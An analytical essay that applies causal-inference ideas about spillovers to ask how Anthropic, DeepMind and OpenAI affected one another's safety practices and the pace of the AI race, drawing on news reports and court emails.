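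Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, worked out what happens when the assumption fails. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, but the treatment spills over, the method gives

measured difference = effect on the treated group − spillover onto the comparison group

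They applied this to a famous study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while Pennsylvania's stayed the same. Average employment at fast-food restaurants then rose by 0.59 full-time workers in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in eastern Pennsylvania, so Card and Krueger put the law's effect at 2.75 extra workers per restaurant. Most of that figure comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. If Pennsylvanians crossed the border for better pay and left restaurants at home short of staff, New Jersey's law caused some of the fall. The law could even have reduced employment in both states and still produced the same estimate.

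A lab can get undeserved credit in the same way. If it makes its rivals more reckless, it looks safer by comparison even though its own conduct hasn't improved.

### A lead of ten points

Suppose a lab scores 60 on some measure of safety and a rival scores 50. Let s be the number of points the lab has added to the rival's score, or taken from it if s is negative. Without the lab's influence, the rival would have scored 50 − s, so

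uncontaminated gap = 60 − (50 − s) = 10 + s

If a lab scores 60 on safety and its rival scores 50, the observed gap is 10 points. But the lab may have influenced the rival's score. If the rival copied safety practices from the lab worth 8 points, it would have scored 42 without the lab, and the gap would be 18. If competition from the lab made the rival cut corners worth 12 points, it would have scored 62, more than the lab. If both happened, the lab's net effect on the rival's score, s, is −4 points, and the gap would be 6.

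Knowing just the direction of the spillover would put a bound on the true effect. Mealli and Viviens show that the true effect is at least as large as the measured one if the spillover is positive, and no larger if it is negative. Frontier labs probably influence each other in both directions at once, so neither bound is safe to use.

The uncontaminated gap still leaves out the lab's effect on the rival. Suppose no other company would have taken the lab's place. In the competitive pressure case, the two companies now average 55, whereas the rival alone would have scored 62. The lab ranks first, but the average company is less safe because the lab exists. In the imitation case, the lab has raised the average from 42 to 55, so its lead of only 10 in the ranking greatly understates how much it improved safety.

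### How Anthropic and its rivals affect each other

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020, and many OpenAI employees saw their departure as a rebuke of Altman's approach, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which Inside Retail reprinted. If the founders would have won some arguments for caution by staying, their departure made OpenAI less cautious, and Anthropic now looks better by comparison than it should. If they would have kept losing those arguments, OpenAI lost little when they left. Any careful habits they left behind make OpenAI more cautious, but they developed those habits as OpenAI employees, so OpenAI would also have them in a world where Anthropic never existed.

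Safety staff have continued to move. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) recounts that Jan Leike quit OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman also left for Anthropic. Such a move can count twice in a comparison. Suppose Anthropic would score 57 and OpenAI 53, and a safety team worth 3 points then moves from OpenAI to Anthropic. The scores become 60 and 50, and the lead grows from 4 points to 10, although the combined score is unchanged. The larger lead overstates what Anthropic has added to the world. However, Leike's complaint suggests that he might have left OpenAI even if Anthropic had not existed. In that case OpenAI loses the 3 points either way, and its score of 50 is a fair guide to the world without Anthropic, at least in this respect.

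If competition from Anthropic makes rivals less careful, comparing Anthropic with them also makes it look better than it should. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. The evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals is better for products than for safety. Inside Retail reports that OpenAI put more resources into its own coding product after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code in late 2025. Rivals influence Anthropic too. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

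Treated units also respond to the treatment of nearby units, and *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) treats this as a separate source of bias. All three labs profess a concern for safety, so each is in effect a treated unit with treated neighbours. If Anthropic would have scored 65 without pressure from the other two, its score of 60 understates what its motives alone would achieve.

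The more rivals copy Anthropic, the smaller its lead over them, so comparing it with them can understate its effect. A completely successful race to the top would leave no lead at all. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) describes the same pattern in trials, where a treatment that affects the untreated group in the same direction can push the measured difference towards zero. Almost identical policies at the three labs therefore wouldn't show that Anthropic made no difference.

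New rules can also make rivals resemble Anthropic without any imitation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the most advanced developers who sign it to adopt one. Suppose such rules raise a rival from 50 to 55 but leave Anthropic at 60 because it already complied. Attributing the 5 points to Anthropic's example would give Anthropic too much credit, and treating 55 as the rival's voluntary standard would overstate what the rival would do without the rules. But if Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, as Amodei says it did, it deserves some credit for the rival's 5 points.

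### Whether Claude hastened ChatGPT

Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 while OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT, and the contrast seems to favour Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo dates Amodei's decision to that summer. Amodei later said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race", NDTV reported.

News of Anthropic's chatbot project reached OpenAI anyway in late 2022, and Altman immediately ordered employees to fast-track a competing product, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November. Inside Retail's copy of the Reuters story adds that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat-based assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. If they would otherwise have kept to that date, the news brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months.

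Other accounts describe more reasons for OpenAI to hurry. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a reprint of a New York Times article from early 2023, reports that some executives feared unnamed "rival companies" would upstage them before GPT-4 was ready. They also thought an early release would bring in feedback to improve the new model. Greg Brockman told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that test users hadn't taken to the chatbot, that attempts to build expert bots for particular professions had run into trouble, and that releasing ChatGPT was almost a "Hail Mary". Kahn noted OpenAI was also raising money at the time, though the company called the timing a coincidence. OpenAI employees told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote. He and Altman wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly.

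These accounts are mostly compatible. OpenAI already had a chatbot and several reasons to release it, but fear of being beaten explains the two-week deadline in a way that a general wish for feedback doesn't. The evidence that Anthropic was one of the feared rivals is weaker, since only Reuters names the company. Reuters's sources were anonymous and spoke more than three years after the launch, when OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to go public first. The New York Times article appeared within about three months of the launch, but the "rival companies" it mentions may or may not have included Anthropic.

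The rumours probably hastened ChatGPT's release, but three and a half months is only a rough estimate of the effect. Another competitor might have alarmed OpenAI in December, in which case Anthropic hastened the release by a few weeks. The effect could also have been larger, because OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT at all, according to a Forbes report that Willison (2025) cites.

The episode weakens the contrast between the two companies. The Verge reports that OpenAI had built much of the system by mid-November but had not tested it for security weaknesses, so staff crammed that work into the two weeks before launch. If Anthropic's project caused the rush, OpenAI's haste that month is poor evidence of how it would have launched a chatbot without Claude. Anthropic still deserves credit for its restraint, but keeping a powerful model private prevents a race only if competitors don't find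 out about it.

### Whether Anthropic's policy produced the others

The race to the top depends on rivals copying Anthropic's good practices, and the leading example is safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came out that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Twelve such policies existed by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

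METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, offers another explanation for that sequence. It says that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that the policy of that September was the first pilot. METR has an interest in claiming credit, but if it is right, the three labs' frameworks may resemble each other because they have a common source.

Governments were also pressing companies to produce safety policies. Britain asked leading AI companies to set out theirs before its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which fell between the publication of Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's. DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to produce frameworks. The dates therefore fit government pressure about as well as imitation. SB 53 and the European code date from 2025, too late to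 explain OpenAI's and DeepMind's first frameworks, though they give both companies a reason to keep their frameworks.

Anthropic may still have been essential if METR's idea needed a company to try it first and OpenAI would not have done so. In that case, METR and Anthropic could each truthfully claim that the frameworks would not exist without them. But if OpenAI was already prepared to write a framework for the British summit, Anthropic's example made it appear a few months earlier at most, or perhaps only changed its contents.

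Anthropic's example and a public promise were together not enough to get some companies to publish a safety framework. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had signed the Seoul commitments but not published one, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

Anthropic probably made it easier for OpenAI to publish a framework, since a company takes less commercial risk when a competitor has already accepted similar limits. The case for its influence on DeepMind is weaker, because DeepMind published eight months after Anthropic, following one summit and only days before another. Publication also doesn't show how much safety improved. A framework raises a rival's score only if it changes what the company does, and some frameworks let a lab relax its safeguards because of what rivals do.

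The evidence that Anthropic hastened ChatGPT is better than the evidence that it spread safety frameworks. Anonymous sources with knowledge of OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT described what prompted it and the plan it replaced, whereas the case for the frameworks rests mainly on the order of publication. Defenders who accept that case should also accept that Anthropic probably sped up ChatGPT. If critics blame Anthropic for ChatGPT because of anonymous accounts, they should be willing to consider similar testimony about the frameworks.

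### Substitutes for a clean comparison

One alternative is to compare a rival with its own past. Mealli and Viviens suggest assuming that, without the treatment, a group's average would have moved by no more than some amount k. Suppose OpenAI scored 55 for safety just before Anthropic's founding and scores 50 now, a change of −5. If its score would have drifted by at most 10 points in either direction without Anthropic, Anthropic's effect on it lies between −15 and +5. To be sure the effect was harmful, we would have to assume that the score would have drifted by less than 5 points.

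It is hard to believe that OpenAI's safety practices would have followed their pre-2021 trend without Anthropic, because the company changed so much. OpenAI had around 375 employees in early 2023, according to Khaleej Times, and roughly 2,000 at the end of 2024, according to The Verge. That growth could have altered its safety practices a great deal even if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic's founders also still worked at OpenAI before 2021, so the trend from that period partly reflects their own influence.

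Event studies look at a much shorter period, usually the days or weeks on either side of an announcement, so slow changes matter less. A researcher might record how long OpenAI tests its models before and after each major Claude release. This works only if rivals don't react in advance. Anthropic launched Claude publicly in March 2023, so a study centred on that date would put ChatGPT's release in the "before" period and treat a possible reaction to Claude as OpenAI's normal behaviour. The British summit came only six weeks after the Responsible Scaling Policy, so any reaction could be to either.

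Firms further from Anthropic are less affected by it but also less similar to it. The same trade-off arises with synthetic controls, the weighted combinations of untreated units that West and colleagues used to test forest projects. *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) notes that researchers often choose neighbouring areas as controls because they resemble the treated area, but the treatment can also affect those neighbours.

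Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, study this problem in estimates of reunification's effect on West Germany's economy. Austria makes up 42% of the synthetic West Germany that researchers use for comparison, but reunification may have affected Austria too. If it had cost Austria $1,000 per person (an invented figure), synthetic West Germany would be $420 too poor, and the estimated cost to the real West Germany would be $420 too low. Dropping Austria removes this error but leaves a much worse match. It also makes the estimated cost about 42% larger, on average, than Di Stefano and Mellace's own method gives.

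Their solution is to keep Austria, build a synthetic control for it too, and solve for both effects at once. This still requires some countries that reunification did not affect. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) also warns that discarding contaminated units is impractical when the treatment has affected most or all units. AI is close to that situation. Chinese developers operate under different laws but have distilled Claude, and Mistral, in France, sells to some of the same kinds of customers as Anthropic. A robotaxi company is far enough removed from Anthropic to be unaffected, but its record on preventing crashes is little evidence of how a profit-driven firm would handle a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

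Tracing individual decisions through documents and testimony does not require a firm that the rival did not affect. The most useful document is a dated plan that a company later abandoned, because it records what the company intended before the rival acted. OpenAI's possible March 2023 launch is evidence of this kind, though it would be stronger if the plan were public and showed how firm the date was. Lawsuits sometimes reveal such details. Inside Retail mentions a deposition about OpenAI's crisis in late 2023, when directors briefly spoke with Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership.

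Witnesses have interests that can bias their memories. OpenAI's employees may prefer to remember ChatGPT as a bold choice rather than a reaction to a competitor, and Anthropic's may remember their policy as the one everybody copied. Documents from the time are harder to distort. For the frameworks, a detailed OpenAI draft from before September 2023 would be strong evidence against Anthropic's influence, while a message from that autumn urging colleagues to match Anthropic's policy would be evidence for it. Amodei claims that other companies adopt a practice once recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. This could be checked by asking those recruits whom they told, then looking at what the companies changed and when.

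## Google without DeepMind

Google was building AI before it bought DeepMind, and it would have carried on without the purchase. Its Brain team, which worked on large neural networks, dates from 2011. With Anthropic, people argue about who would have filled its place at the frontier. With DeepMind there is less to argue about, because Google would have been at the frontier either way. The natural baseline is therefore Google without DeepMind, but that could mean three things:

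- **Only Brain.** Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman never start DeepMind, and the people who would have worked there go elsewhere, some of them to Google.
- **Independence.** DeepMind turns Google down in 2014, or wins its freedom later.
- **Another buyer.** Facebook or Elon Musk owns DeepMind.

All three apply only to the years before April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind and Brain. The two staffs have worked together on the same models since then, so removing DeepMind today would remove Google's whole frontier lab.

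### The sale and its safeguards

DeepMind sold itself because it needed money. Sebastian Mallaby described the sale at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. He had interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for his history of the lab, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). The investor Peter Thiel had paid about $2 million for half the company, but his partners lost patience with a firm that had no product. Google bought DeepMind for £400 million in early 2014 and later spent nearly a billion dollars a year on its research.

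Facebook seems to have had a real interest in buying DeepMind. Hassabis went to dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, partly to hurry Google along, and tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was as excited about those as he was about AI, so Hassabis decided he wasn't serious. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong forum post assessing Mallaby's history, Facebook offered more money than Google. Both accounts come from Mallaby, and neither gives a figure. Musk also tried to buy the company, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power.

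Turning down the higher price was a real sacrifice, but it is weak evidence of concern for safety. The LessWrong reviewer thinks Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

He also obtained safeguards. 9to5Google, relaying a report in the magazine *1843*, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the sale. It stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Nobody outside knew who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

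This was a remarkable concession from a buyer, but it covered only one distant event. Someone would also have to decide when a model counted as general intelligence. A chatbot launch or a late safety report would not have triggered it.

Oversight by outsiders went badly too. People who know enough about AI to supervise a lab may also want a lab of their own. DeepMind held a safety board meeting at SpaceX in 2015, with Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman among the guests. Both soon backed OpenAI, which set out to challenge Google's lead, and Hassabis felt they had used what they heard at the meeting to double-cross him.

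DeepMind then spent years trying to loosen Google's control, and Mallaby gives the attempts a chapter. Suleyman pushed hardest for an ethics and safety board. The talks failed in 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that year that a council of mostly senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. DeepMind replied that it had explored various structures over the years and still had operational autonomy. There is no public record of the 2014 board overruling Google.

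### What Brain did on its own

Google Brain is a better guide to a Google without DeepMind than any rival company is, because it had the same owner, the same chips and the same search business to protect. But it is an imperfect baseline because DeepMind's presence affected it. The two labs competed from 2014, and Mallaby says they did not get on.

Google would almost certainly have reached the frontier of AI with Google Brain alone. In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Brain and Google Research, published the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On its website, Google DeepMind also credits Brain with an image generator, language models that control robots, and contributions to Bard, Google's first answer to ChatGPT.

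In an interview transcribed on Versolexis, Hassabis said that Brain, Google Research and DeepMind had made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. He was praising his own company, and he did not say how much each group had contributed. Of his two examples, only the Go-playing system AlphaGo came from DeepMind. The other, the transformer, matters more to chatbots, although the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo now helps to train models to reason. DeepMind was slower to see how far language models would go. Around 2019 it underestimated scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and it fell behind for a while.

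Google Brain did safety research too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential paper, had two lead authors at Brain, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. Google could evidently produce such work without DeepMind, but it didn't keep Amodei and Olah, who were among the best at it. Both left for OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

DeepMind also had little to do with Google's caution over chatbots. Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model built by its own researchers, in May 2021 but did not open it to the general public. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more conservatively.

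A profit-driven firm with a valuable search engine would have been careful for the same reason. ChatGPT then made waiting look worse for business than releasing, and Google opened Bard to the public less than four months later. DeepMind also had an unreleased chatbot, Sparrow, in 2022. Both labs held back, so DeepMind's founding concern with safety probably made little difference to this decision.

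### The 2023 merger

After ChatGPT, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, combined Brain and DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Mallaby says the combined team overtook OpenAI within two and a half years, even though the usual business wisdom about mergers is that joining two rival teams eight time zones apart should produce chaos. He thinks the key was Hassabis's background in designing games.

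If so, DeepMind gave Google a leader who made it faster. But Hassabis has credited the improvement partly to pooling the company's talent and computing power. Without DeepMind, Google would have had only one lab and nothing to pool, so some of the gain from the merger only reversed the harm of splitting those resources between two labs. The lead did not last either. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, which some insiders blamed partly on low morale.

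Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers that would leave fewer rivals in the race. Merging Brain and DeepMind made one company faster but did not reduce the number of competing companies, because both labs already had the same owner, who could restrain them.

### What DeepMind added

DeepMind may have affected the AI race most by making other people want to join it. When AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in Seoul in 2016, AI went, in Mallaby's account, from nerdy obscurity to something like notoriety. Musk's interest began earlier. He told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would protect humanity if anything went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to work on AI too.

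In the earlier model of equal labs, three labs that would each take 24 months on average produce a first arrival in 8 months on average. Suppose Google is one of the three and would be only 60% as productive without DeepMind. Removing DeepMind then lengthens the average wait to 24/2.6, or 9.2 months, a delay of 1.2 months. But if one of the two rivals exists only because of DeepMind, that rival disappears too, and the wait becomes 24/1.6, or 15 months, a delay of 7 months. The 60% is invented, but the example shows that DeepMind's direct help to Google could affect the timing much less than a single competitor it drew in.

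Critics would still have to show that DeepMind was the cause. Musk had also quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called it speciesist to worry about AI replacing humanity. A powerful AI team under Page might have been enough to bring Musk into OpenAI, even without Hassabis.

DeepMind's safety research counts in the lab's favor, though not all of it was clearly beneficial. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI published a method for training AI on human preferences. It gave developers a way to teach a model what people want, and OpenAI later used the approach to make ChatGPT a product people liked. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper whose lead author worked at DeepMind, was a clearer benefit. It argued that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, four months before Anthropic published the first safety framework.

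DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is harder to credit to its founding mission. Meta, which was not founded on such a mission, has also published a framework, and a Google with only Brain would have faced pressure from the same summits and laws. DeepMind may still have improved the framework's contents. The Future of Life Institute credits the latest update with covering manipulation, misaligned models and the risks of using a model inside the company.

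Without DeepMind, Google might have lacked a leader who talks about catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous researcher at Brain, resigned in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Hassabis has discussed them while running DeepMind, and Mallaby is convinced that he is sincere. Hassabis has also said he would support a pause in frontier development, though, like the other labs' leaders, only if competitors in several countries stopped too.

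It is less clear that his words have changed what Google does. The institute's reviewers saw a gap between Hassabis's public statements and Google's political behavior, and called the company largely uncooperative on policy. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, because the race with China made it so hard to slow down alone.

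### What DeepMind decides and what Alphabet decides

DeepMind deserves praise or blame only for decisions it can make or influence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has never published a full account of how power is divided between it and DeepMind, but the broad division can be inferred from what each has done.

| Decision | Who seems to make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Research, safety tests, text of the safety framework | Mostly DeepMind | Its staff do the work and publish it |
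| Launch dates and model documentation | DeepMind and Google together | DeepMind builds Gemini and Google sells it |
| Military contracts and lobbying | Google | Both involve the whole company |
| Mergers and the choice of the lab's leader | Pichai | He merged the labs, and the lab's head reports to him |

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, and dropped the promise in February 2025. The promise covered the whole company, so DeepMind could not have removed it alone. But Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change with James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, and they argued that democracies should lead in AI. This was awkward for Hassabis, because TIME had reported in 2024 that when DeepMind's founders sold the company, they got Google to promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes.

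A Google with only Brain would probably have dropped the pledge too. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. So DeepMind probably had almost no effect on the outcome, but Hassabis is still answerable for having defended the decision.

The late documentation for Gemini 2.5 is easier to attribute to DeepMind, which by then built the models, ran the safety tests and housed the team behind the Gemini app. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. Critics said this broke Google's promises to governments about transparency. Google answered that the release was only experimental, although the public could already use the model. Google's executives may have set a date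 that left no time for the card, or DeepMind may have given it low priority. Internal launch plans would show which. Either way, it is hard to see any benefit from DeepMind's mission here, even though OpenAI did worse the next month by releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

In its Summer 2026 index, the institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. An earlier version of the framework gave two DeepMind councils and a Google compliance council as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability. The April 2026 version refers only to "the appropriate governance function". It names no executive responsible for risk and no board committee, and it describes no audit.

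At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make such decisions, and at OpenAI a board committee can reverse them. Neither arrangement guarantees that anyone will say no, but outsiders at least know whom to hold responsible.

Not knowing who has the final say also makes DeepMind's effect on Google harder to judge. If a DeepMind council can block a launch, DeepMind has given Google a safety check that Brain might never have created. If Pichai can overrule everyone, the lab's concern about safety protects the public only as far as he allows. Google told the institute that it had fully implemented the framework, but that doesn't settle who makes the final decision.

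### The verdict under each version

If DeepMind had stayed independent, it would probably have moved more slowly and had stronger safeguards, so the sale to Google looks bad for safety. Mallaby doubts that DeepMind could have afforded to stay independent. The LessWrong reviewer replies that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed it was possible, though hard, to raise enough money. But investors in 2014 had not seen ChatGPT, and OpenAI ended up relying on Microsoft. An independent DeepMind might have had to accept a less patient backer than Google.

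Jeff Dean's departure is some evidence that Alphabet's ownership limits what researchers can do. He left in August 2026, after 27 years at Google, to start a public benefit corporation, and said the new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Evidence that DeepMind was months from collapse in 2013 would weaken the case for DeepMind staying independent, since its researchers might have ended up at Google or Facebook anyway.

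If Facebook had bought DeepMind, the result would probably have been worse. Reviewers for the institute graded Meta, as Facebook is now called, below Google DeepMind. Meta also spent years releasing the weights of its leading models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. DeepMind's founders might have made Facebook more careful, so Meta's record is only a rough guide. But a Facebook purchase would also have made DeepMind and Google Brain competitors under different owners from 2014. Musk worried about AI far more openly than Zuckerberg did, yet xAI, which he later founded, received a failing grade. The terms of the rejected offers could change this verdict, particularly if either buyer had promised an ethics board with more power than Google's.

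With only Brain, Google would still have had the transformer, a cautious legal department and some safety research, but probably no leader as worried about catastrophe as DeepMind's. DeepMind seems to have made Google somewhat more careful and the whole field faster. The faster pace probably matters more, because DeepMind attracted competitors, so on balance this comparison counts against DeepMind. Proof that Musk would have backed a rival to Google anyway would mean DeepMind was responsible for much less of the harm. Records of DeepMind staff stopping or delaying a dangerous launch would be evidence that it did more good.

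A change of leadership at DeepMind, announced in August 2026, may provide some evidence of how much Hassabis restrained Google. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would give up running the lab to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over, reporting to Pichai. In a memo quoted by Axios, Kavukcuoglu promised that the mission would not change and called for "absolute intention and velocity". If safety testing becomes less thorough and documentation comes out later, Hassabis was probably restraining Google more than outsiders could see. If nothing changes, either his influence was small or it has outlasted his time in charge. This test is rough because Kavukcuoglu is also a DeepMind veteran and several other senior researchers left at the same time.

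## OpenAI and the Google lead it was founded to challenge

Google would have been at the frontier with or without DeepMind, and that prospect worried OpenAI's founders. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied the same evening that this was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the exchange from the court record of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

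The baseline for OpenAI's founders was a world in which Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, reached human-level AI first and was the only company to have it.

### The argument in the emails

Set out as premises, the case for founding OpenAI was roughly this:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing advanced AI.
2. Without a new competitor, Google will develop it first.
3. That would give one company too much power.
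4. A new lab could beat Google and still hold the technology on everyone's behalf.
5. So somebody should found that lab.

Altman thought he could recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. He proposed that a non-profit hold the technology for the world while the staff earned pay like that at a start-up, and he promised to support all regulation. He gave no reason for the third premise in his May email, but in June he told Musk that a "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. Musk was blunter in 2016, when he wrote that he feared what would happen if DeepMind won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

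The first premise has held so far, but it is about stopping AI, and slowing it down is a more modest aim. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* now proposes pacing frontier AI development through collective action among labs, backed by governments. Such an agreement would have needed far fewer signatories in 2015, though few people then thought one was necessary.

The second premise was plausible, since Google's researchers went on to publish the transformer. But Google might not have stayed alone for long. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment so OpenAI would not sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", according to emails quoted by Fortune (2024).

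Events have supported the third premise. Less than two years after its founding, OpenAI, which was meant to prevent concentrated power, nearly gave that power to one of its founders. In September 2017, during negotiations over a new company structure, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, but they told Musk that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control too. They also told Altman that they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

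The fourth premise was half right, because OpenAI overtook Google for a time but could not raise enough money to do so as a non-profit. An email listed in The Tech Emails Files shows that Altman asked Musk in February 2016 for $20 million a year for three years. According to OpenAI, Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave a little over $90 million. Together that is roughly a seventh of the $1 billion in the announcement. Musk had come to think the project needed billions every year.

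Both sides in *Musk v. Altman* chose which emails to publish. OpenAI released emails in March and December 2024 that supported its defence, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines them with emails from the lawsuit. The emails are good evidence of what the founders told each other, but weaker evidence of which motive mattered most.

### Whether OpenAI dispersed control or started a race

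No company has the monopoly that Altman and Musk feared, and the lead in capabilities has passed from one company to another about every four months since GPT-4. In his June 2015 email, Altman also described the mission as "individual empowerment", and anyone can now use a model that only Google's staff might otherwise have had. But the public has gained little control over the technology, because a handful of companies still decide what to train and release.

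Whether this was a good trade depends on how dangerous Google would have been alone. As an invented example, suppose a lone Google has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic accident and, if it avoids one, a 20% chance of abusing its monopoly. The chance that things go well is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If a race with OpenAI raises the chance of an accident to 25% but cuts the chance of abuse to 5%, the chance that things go well is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71%, so founding OpenAI makes almost no difference. If Google's chance of abusing a monopoly were 30%, the lone-Google figure would fall to 63%, and founding OpenAI would look like a clear improvement. If that chance were 10%, the lone-Google figure would rise to 81%, and founding OpenAI would look like a serious mistake.

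In his May email, Altman left the risk of accidents out of this calculation. He considered whether someone other than Google should develop AI first, but not how Google would respond to having a rival.

### How Google responded to ChatGPT

In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and that Pichai had redirected several teams to AI products. The Times reported in January 2023 that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned to review the plans. Google intended to unveil more than 20 AI products that year, speed up its internal reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

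Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". A promotional example of Bard's answers contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

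Google's leaders have since described what they would otherwise have done. Pichai said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, and that the product still had too many problems when ChatGPT came out. Brin said that December that Google had invested too little in the technology and had been too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things. Brin's account suggests that Google would have waited longer than Pichai said, and Pichai has an interest in showing that it was nearly ready.

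If Pichai is right, ChatGPT brought Google's chatbot forward by only a few months. Google's decisions to accept more risk and shorten its reviews probably mattered more, because they affect every later product. So did the merger of Brain and DeepMind, which gave Google a single lab to compete with. OpenAI therefore bears a good deal of responsibility for the race, though Anthropic may share some of it if news of Claude hastened ChatGPT's release.

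### OpenAI compared with an ordinary start-up

A world in which Google alone led AI is the right baseline for judging OpenAI's founding. One can compare OpenAI's behaviour since then with what an ordinary venture-backed start-up would have done in its place. Such a firm would have had no non-profit parent, set no limit on its investors' profits and made no promise to help a competitor.

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the caps belonged to the non-profit. The caps gave investors less reason to favour a reckless gamble on an enormous payoff, though a possible hundredfold return was still a strong incentive to take risks.

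The cap disappeared in October 2025, when OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. To see what it gave up, let C be the most that all the capped investors could ever take out and V the total the company eventually pays its owners. Leaving aside a warrant that could give the foundation more shares later, its income is

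under the caps: V − C (or nothing, if V is below C)

after the restructuring: 0.26 × V

The non-profit gets the same amount under both arrangements when V is about 1.35 times C. If C and V were both $1 trillion (an invented figure), the non-profit would get nothing under the old arrangement and $260 billion under the new one. If V were $5 trillion instead, it would get $4 trillion under the old arrangement and $1.3 trillion under the new one. So the restructuring favours the non-profit if OpenAI does fairly well, but favours investors if it succeeds on the scale its founders imagined.

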